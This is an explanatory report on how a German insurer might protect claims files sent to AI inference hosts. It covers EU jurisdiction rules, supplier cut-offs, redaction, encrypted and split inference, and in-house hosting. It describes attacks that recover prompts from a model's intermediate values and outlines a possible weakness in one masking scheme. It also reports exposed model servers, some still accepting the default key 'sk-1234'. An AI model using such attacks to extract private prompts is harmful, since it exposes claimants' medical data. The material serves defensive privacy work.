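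Since August 2026, the EU's e-evidence regulation has let a prosecutor or judge in one member state send an order directly to a provider in another. The provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation covers services for which storing data is a defining component, so it probably covers an inference host that keeps conversation histories but may not cover one that stores nothing.

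European states, like the United States under the CLOUD Act, claim powers over data abroad. The Justice Department lists France, Belgium, Denmark, Ireland and Spain among the countries that do so, and Hemmings and colleagues describe Belgian rulings that required Yahoo and Skype to produce evidence stored outside Belgium. American law has more effect because so many large providers are American.

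Investigators need the same legal grounds to read what tenants send to a state-sponsored AI factory as they would at a private host. But the state may appoint the factory's managers and pay its bills, and its administrators may be public employees. An informal request from a ministry would be harder for them to refuse than for a private company with lawyers and a reputation to protect.

A German court can still order the insurer to produce the claims file if the insurer runs inference on its own premises, but the insurer then knows about the order and can contest it. If the order goes to a host, the insurer may find out months later or never, so it should require the host to notify it whenever the law allows.

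### How the EU grades sovereignty

The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework, published in October 2025 for its own purchases of cloud services, turns sovereignty into a score. It has eight objectives, each with a weight:

| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% |
| Strategic control, including ownership | 15% |
| Operations | 15% |
| Technology, including openness | 15% |
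| Law and jurisdiction | 10% |
| Data and AI | 10% |
| Security and compliance | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% |

The framework also has five assurance levels. At level 0, non-EU parties have exclusive control. At level 1, EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce. At level 2, it is enforceable, but important foreign dependencies remain. At level 3, foreign parties have only marginal control. At level 4, the service is under complete EU control with no critical foreign dependencies.

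The buyer sets a minimum level for each objective and rejects any bidder that misses one. The weighted score then helps rank the rest. The minimums matter more than the total, because a host could score zero on law and jurisdiction, get full marks on everything else, and still total 90%. An insurer worried about foreign courts should ask for the host's level on law and jurisdiction and ignore the total. Few hosts that run on NVIDIA chips could honestly claim level 4 for their supply chain.

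The Commission proposed a broader law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, on 3 June 2026. It was still in the legislative process in late November, so no host can yet claim to comply with it. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the proposal responds to Europe's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign providers. Several European organisations support it, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory.

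The proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reported that no American provider could legally meet the standards because of the CLOUD Act. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a critique by a European digital policy group, argues instead that the proposal is likely to "preserve the status quo", partly because one legal threshold, contributing to the preservation of public order, excludes too much of what public bodies do.

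Both could be partly right, since a strict standard changes little if buyers seldom have to apply it. Open Future's reading deserves more weight because it examines the procurement rules directly. Members of the European Parliament may still change those rules. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on 11 November that members were pushing to reduce dependence on foreign providers. The insurer isn't a public body, so the law would affect it mainly through what hosts build and advertise.

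### Who may use an EU-funded AI factory

A German insurer probably couldn't use a EuroHPC AI factory for claims, even if it considered one the safest choice. Under the terms EuroHPC introduced in 2025, start-ups and smaller firms in the EU and associated countries can apply for free computing time for AI projects. They can get a small trial allocation, up to 50,000 GPU-hours after a quick review, or more after a fuller one.

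Eight GPUs running day and night would use 50,000 GPU-hours in about 260 days. That is generous for a start-up adapting a model. But each allocation has an end date, and an insurer with 1,000 claims a day needs a service that keeps running. A large insurer would also be unlikely to qualify for free time.

### Who can switch it off

A host can keep all its secrets and still fail because a foreign supplier stops serving it. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, and restored them after the company went to court in Delhi. An American supplier had applied European law to a customer in India, so a host may lose a service because of laws from outside the supplier's home country.

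Europeans worry more about the US government. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said that it had not stopped serving the ICC. A few weeks earlier, it had promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services. A legal challenge might delay such an order, but Microsoft would have to comply if it lost.

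Export controls can affect chips in much the same way. In January 2025 the American government announced limits on exports of advanced AI chips to most countries. Germany, France and eight other EU members were exempt, but the remaining 17 were not. A Polish AI factory could therefore have faced limits that a German one would not, although both countries are in the EU and NATO. The next administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

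Model makers can withdraw access too. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever those companies operate. A German insurer with a new Chinese majority owner could lose access to Claude even if its servers stayed where they were.

How soon a cut-off would hurt depends on what the supplier withdraws.

| What the supplier withdraws | Effect on the insurer |
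|---|---|
| An LLM provider API | Summaries stop at once |
| The key to a closed model's weights | The model fails the next time it starts |
| A licence for management software | Depends on whether and when the software checks it |
| Security updates | The host keeps running but becomes easier to attack |
| New chips | No immediate effect, but the host can't expand or replace failed parts |
| Future versions of an open model | The version that the insurer has already downloaded keeps working |

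The Munich factory could keep running for some years under an embargo on new chips, but its plans to grow depend on NVIDIA. T-Systems can keep running an open model on its existing servers without anyone's permission, which puts it in a much better position than a customer of a closed American API, whose provider can refuse any request. This ability to continue service is a stronger argument for sovereign hosts than secrecy.

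### Whether sovereign hosts are less secure

A sovereign host may protect the claims file from a foreign court but still lose it to an attacker. The largest cloud companies can afford to hire more security staff, pay outsiders to find flaws, and keep copies at many sites, which smaller national providers often can't. The provider that let SemiAnalysis see every tenant's monitoring data had its own country's intelligence agency as a customer.

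In September 2025, a fire at a state data centre in Daejeon destroyed a storage system that South Korean civil servants used for their documents. The system had no backup elsewhere, so much of the data was lost even though it was stored in the country, on a host that the state owned and ran.

Defenders of sovereign hosts reply that a provider's size does not guarantee security either. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to read email at 22 organisations, including American government departments. A federal review board found that the intrusion was preventable and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Defenders can also argue that even perfect security does not protect against a lawful order, because the provider itself gives the access.

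Whether moving to a domestic host is safer depends on the customer. Suppose the insurer puts the yearly chance of an American order reaching its files at 0.1%, and the yearly chance of a breach at 1% with a large American host and 2% with a small domestic one. On these invented numbers, moving to the domestic host removes the 0.1% risk of an order but raises the risk of a breach by one percentage point. A breach would probably also do more harm, since a thief would use the database password, while an investigator would usually want one person's file.

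A defence ministry or a company that competes with American rivals for contracts might reasonably put the first number much higher. If the insurer finds a domestic host as secure as the American one, the objection no longer applies. It should test the host's security directly, because neither the owner's nationality nor a sovereignty score shows whether the host installs its updates.

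## Protections the enterprise keeps in its own hands

The insurer can test a host carefully, but it can't watch what happens there every day. It can still limit the damage from a careless or dishonest host by changing what it sends or who receives it, or by keeping the file in the building.

### Removing names before sending

The easiest measure is to remove identifying details from the file before sending it. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of tool for this. One uses a model trained to spot names, dates and places, and replaces each with its category, so a date becomes "DATE". Others change individual characters, or swap words and whole sentences for others with a similar meaning.

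For a claims summary, replacing names consistently works better than deleting them, because the model can still distinguish who did what. The insurer's software can change the claimant's name to "Person 1" and the doctor's to "Person 2", keep the list of names and labels on its own machine, and put the names back when the summary returns. The host never receives the replaced names, so none of the six adversaries can get them from it.

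Batan Arachchige and colleagues point out that all these tools make the answer less useful, and that some tasks depend on exact details. If the tool turns every date into DATE, the model can't determine whether treatment began before the accident, which may be the point in dispute. The insurer could instead shift all the dates in a file by the same secret number of days, which preserves the gaps between them.

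A tool's accuracy is also lower per file than per detail. If a file contains 40 identifying details and the tool has a 99% chance of catching each, it catches all 40 only 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰). About 330 of the insurer's 1,000 daily files would then go out with at least one detail left in. The insurer should measure the tool's accuracy on its own files, since medical letters may be harder to redact than the vendor's test text. If staff check 300 redacted files and find nothing missed, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of files contain a missed detail.

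Even a perfectly redacted file can identify someone. Suppose a reader can tell that the claimant lives in a town of 20,000 people. Age and sex narrow that to about 125. If one resident in 500 had a motorcycle accident that year, the expected number of other people who fit the description is 0.25. The local newspaper may also have printed the claimant's name.

Replacing words at random can leave most of a prompt recoverable. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* tested Cape, a tool that does this. An attacker who saw the model's intermediate values still recovered 84% to 86% of the prompt's tokens, compared with 97% to 99% without protection. These figures include harmless words, so they don't measure how many names the attacker recovered.

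### Computing on encrypted data

When a model summarizes a medical file, redaction can't hide the diagnosis, because the model needs it to write the summary. Homomorphic encryption could hide the whole file by letting the host compute on encrypted data without decrypting it.

A toy version shows how this is possible. The insurer picks a secret number, 10,007. To encrypt a digit, it adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of the secret number:

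3 becomes 3 + 40 + (5 × 10,007) = 50,078

2 becomes 2 + 60 + (8 × 10,007) = 80,118

The host multiplies the two results and gets 4,012,149,204, without knowing the secret. The insurer divides that by 10,007 and takes the remainder, 2,666. Its last digit is 6, which is 3 × 2. Addition works the same way.

The random part has grown from 43 and 62 to 2,666. Another multiplication by 50,078 would push it past 10,007, and the last digit would come out wrong. Real schemes use far larger numbers but still allow only a limited number of multiplications before the host must refresh the encrypted data, a computationally intensive step called bootstrapping. Models also constantly use functions such as division, which these schemes must approximate with additions and multiplications or with encrypted lookup tables.

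Several 2026 papers give current speeds. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) and *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) report the time to generate each token. Kanpak and Unat's system also chooses each token under encryption, so the customer can go offline until the answer is ready. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) give speeds only for reading a short prompt.

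| Source | Model | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One output token | One A100 GPU | 5.2 to 6.8 minutes |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | One output token, with only the last 128 input tokens encrypted | Eight RTX 4090 GPUs | 33 seconds |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | One output token, with the customer offline | One H100 GPU | 544 seconds |
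| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Reading 128 encrypted tokens | One H100, or eight | 94.5 seconds, or 25.3 |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Reading 128 encrypted tokens | One H100 GPU | 366.4 seconds |

Yu and colleagues' time per output token rises with the length of the text, from 5.4 minutes at about 2,000 tokens to 6.8 minutes at about 8,000. At those speeds, a 500-token summary of the 6,000-token claims file would take 45 to 57 hours. The insurer would need about 1,900 to 2,400 GPUs running around the clock to summarize 1,000 files a day, not counting the time to read the files. The model Yu and colleagues timed has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the insurer's.

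Park and colleagues' method is faster partly because it encrypts only the end of the prompt. This suits a short private question about a long public document. It is less suited to a claims file, where most of the text is private, because 128 tokens is only about 500 characters.

The technology is improving quickly. A system built by You and colleagues ran BERT-Base, a small language model, on encrypted text in 24.6 seconds on one A100, compared with 602 seconds for an earlier system. But in *SoK*, a survey of the field, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) still describe encrypted inference as roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference and impractical for many uses where a person is waiting. Most of the team works for Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so they had little reason to be pessimistic.

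Homomorphic encryption would stop all six adversaries from reading the file at the host, because the key never leaves the insurer. It doesn't guarantee a correct summary, because a host that computed something else would return a wrong summary that was still correctly encrypted. Fan and colleagues assume that the host follows the protocol, and they treat the prompt's length and the running time as public.

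Multi-party computation divides the data between companies instead. To hide the number 7, the insurer could send 912 to one company and 95 to another. The shares add up to 1,007, and only the last three digits count, which gives 7. Either share alone looks random. The companies can add shared numbers without talking to each other, but must exchange messages to multiply them.

Those messages are the main overhead. *Beyond Latency* (2026), which compares the two approaches, uses a round trip of 70 milliseconds for distant servers and 0.02 milliseconds for neighbouring ones. If a token took 1,000 rounds of messages, the waiting alone would add 70 seconds over the long link and 0.02 seconds over the short one. Putting both servers in one building would avoid the long delay, but one technician could then reach both shares. *FuseFSS* (2026), a recent two-server system with one GPU on each side,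 also needs fresh key material for every inference. PUMA, an older system that Fan and colleagues cite, took about five minutes to generate a token with a 7-billion-parameter model.

The secrecy depends on the companies not colluding. An intruder would have to break into both, and a state would have to compel both. A German insurer that used two American companies would gain little protection from an American court, since the court could compel both.

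### Splitting the model

A much faster method keeps a small part of the computation in a protected place and sends the heavy multiplications to an ordinary GPU. The GPU receives only intermediate values, which look like meaningless numbers, but an attacker can turn them back into text. Batan Arachchige and colleagues trained a model to do this and recovered almost 80% of the prompt. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, the best attack recovered 98.6% of the tokens in a set of patient notes, the test data most like a claims file.

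The values must therefore be masked. Talaria, the system that paper proposes, runs the protected part in a confidential VM at the cloud provider. Suppose the private values are 5 and 8, and the provider's secret weights are 3 and 1. The model must compute (5 × 3) + (8 × 1) = 23.

1. During setup, the protected part sends the GPU two public numbers, 20 and 10. The GPU returns (20 × 3) + (10 × 1) = 70.
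2. For this token, the protected part picks a secret multiplier, 7. It adds 140 and 70 to the private values and sends 145 and 78.
3. The GPU returns (145 × 3) + (78 × 1) = 513.
4. The protected part subtracts 7 × 70 = 490, which leaves 23.

With masking, the best of three known attacks recovered an average of 1.34% of prompt tokens, and the model's answers did not change. Talaria was also faster than the other designs that the paper tested with confidential VMs.

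However, the masking formula appears to have a gap. The provider knows that the two masks are always in the ratio 20 to 10, so it can calculate 145 − (2 × 78) = −11, which equals 5 − (2 × 8) whatever the secret multiplier was. This gives it an exact relation between the private values. If a model has 4,096 values per token and the setup uses *m* sets of public numbers, the provider can find 4,096 − *m* such relations for every token. The paper's privacy proof assumes masks that are random in every direction, which these are not. Three existing attacks failed, as the 1.34% shows, but an attack designed around this structure might do much better.

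SpliTEE, a system built by Batan Arachchige and colleagues, adds random noise to the values and removes its effect afterwards. The noise satisfies differential privacy, which limits how much the GPU can learn. For any two possible inputs, the chance of seeing a particular masked value can differ by a factor of at most *e*^ε. That factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, so the value is almost no help in telling the inputs apart, but it rises to about 148 when ε is 5.

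A smaller ε requires more noise, and computers store only a limited number of digits. A machine that keeps seven digits turns 0.1234567 + 10,000 into 10,000.12, and subtracting the 10,000 leaves 0.12. SpliTEE therefore needs noise large enough to hide the prompt but small enough to keep the answer accurate. In tests with models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, the attack on masked values did no better than guessing tokens that unrelated prompts have in common.

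SpliTEE ran nearly twice as fast as a model run entirely in a TEE on the main processor, but that is a slow baseline. A well-configured confidential GPU loses only a few percent of its speed, so splitting is most useful where the host has no such GPUs.

Both systems assume the provider follows the protocol, and both exclude side channels. They also rely on a TEE in the provider's building, which has the weaknesses that TEE.fail and DDRop exposed. The insurer could avoid relying on that TEE by running the protected part on its own server, but every multiplication step would then require an exchange over the internet. With 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and 20 milliseconds per exchange, each token would take at least 6.4 seconds, and a 500-token summary would take at least 53 minutes.

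### Real passwords, false passwords and a fixed host

The insurer can protect the password without advanced mathematics, because the password isn't needed for a summary. A program on the insurer's side can search outgoing text for credentials and block any request that contains one. Such programs easily recognise cloud keys, which have a fixed format, but may miss a password that someone made up. The insurer should therefore also keep passwords out of email and replace permanent ones with credentials that expire after, say, 15 minutes. The thieves Dragos caught tried some stolen keys within hours, and credentials like these would have expired by then.

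An agent needs a credential to work in the claims database, but the model doesn't need to have it. The model can write the request, and software on the insurer's own machine can add the credential before sending the request to the database.

The insurer can also copy Dragos's method and plant false credentials in its own traffic. Suppose it mixes ten invented claims files into each day's 1,000, each with a different working login to an empty account. If a thief copies everything and has a 5% chance of trying each login, the chance of an alarm is 40% on the first day (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 97% within a week. If the insurer uses separate logins for each host and route, it can tell where the leak is. The extra files cost a few cents a day. This method doesn't prevent theft, and it detects only thieves who try the logins.

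If the insurer uses a router, it should name one exact host in its settings and forbid the router to switch to another. This leaves the insurer with fewer companies to examine but no spare host. If two hosts each fail 0.5% of the time, independently, a single host is down for about 44 hours a year, while both are down at once for about 13 minutes. Approving two hosts in advance is a compromise. The setting controls only the router, so planted logins are still useful for catching a host that forwards requests elsewhere.

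### Running an open model in-house

The insurer can run an open model on its own servers instead of using a host. Other tenants, the host's staff, routers and the host's retention terms then no longer matter, and a court that wants the file has to ask the insurer.

This is expensive for a small workload. The insurer's 1,000 files a day come to about 195 million tokens a month. Processing them would cost around $31 at Saturn Cloud's token price, compared with at least $15,000 to rent a server with eight H100s. Buying one takes a large upfront payment. A smaller model would need less hardware but might write worse summaries.

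The insurer also has to do the security work itself, and many people who run their own models do it badly. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reported in September that Mysterium VPN researchers had found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet. Only 2%, about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires a login before the server responds.

The scan is good evidence that this mistake is common, but it doesn't mean that 98% of organisations with their own models leave them open. Scanners can't detect servers behind a firewall. If a million organisations ran private models, 36,769 would be less than 4% of them. A missing gate also doesn't prove that a stranger can use the server, because the program itself may check for a key. Some of the endpoints may be hobbyists' machines or researchers' decoys.

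Counts also depend heavily on what the scanner looks for. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys, another scanning company, found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% in nine months. That figure includes automation tools as well as models, and Censys notes that exposure doesn't prove a server is vulnerable.

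Tests that try to use a server show more about the danger. After finding many servers that required no login, the security company Intruder sent the word "Hello" to those running Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) explains that Ollama comes without a login check and counts 12,269 open copies, 1,364 of them in Germany. Strangers could run the models and sometimes copy privately trained weights. They would not automatically see earlier prompts, but a model trained on claims files might repeat parts of those files.

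Wiz tested whether exposed LiteLLM gateways still accepted the administrator key printed as an example, and 294 of 3,074 did, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026). LiteLLM connects a company's programs to outside models, so anyone who got in could find the company's keys for those models. An insurer that installs such a gateway to control its traffic could give strangers access to its model accounts if it leaves the example key in place.

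The insurer should take ordinary precautions: put the model on a network that the internet can't reach, require a login even there, replace every example key, and scan its own addresses regularly.

### What to do with the claims file

The table covers adversaries who try to read the file, and leaves aside those who change the answer or interrupt the service.

| Measure | Adversaries it stops | What remains | Main cost |
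|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing identifiers | All six, for the details it removes | Missed details and identification from context | Some loss of answer quality |
| Homomorphic encryption | All six, at the host | The file's length | Days per summary |
| Multi-party computation | Anyone who controls only one company | Collusion, or orders to both companies | Minutes per token, and a second host |
| Masked split with a TEE | Operator's staff and intruders on the GPU server, if the mask holds | Physical attacks and side channels | Special software at the host |
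| Removing credentials | All six, for the credentials | The rest of the file | Very little |
| Planted logins | None, but they can expose a thief | Readers who don't use them | A few cents a day |
| Fixing the host | The staff and intruders of every host it rules out | Everyone at the chosen host | Less reliable service |
| Running a model in-house | The host's staff, other tenants, and a model maker that would otherwise receive prompts | Intruders, the insurer's own staff, burglars and the state at home | Hardware and security staff |

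The insurer should first change the password immediately, since the file may already have gone to a host, and then block outgoing credentials from that point on. These steps remove the largest danger, which is to the whole database, at almost no expense.

The enterprise should then replace the claimant's name, address and policy number, shift the dates, and leave the diagnosis in place. A thief would usually learn the diagnosis but not whose it is. For most files, these changes and a single approved host with decoy logins are reasonable protection.

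Some files will still identify the claimant, such as one about an assault that the newspapers covered. If these make up 5% of the total, the insurer has 50 a day, or about 325,000 tokens. A smaller open model on one in-house GPU could summarize them overnight, and staff could write the summaries themselves if the model's weren't good enough. Homomorphic encryption would need about 100 GPUs for the same 50 files.
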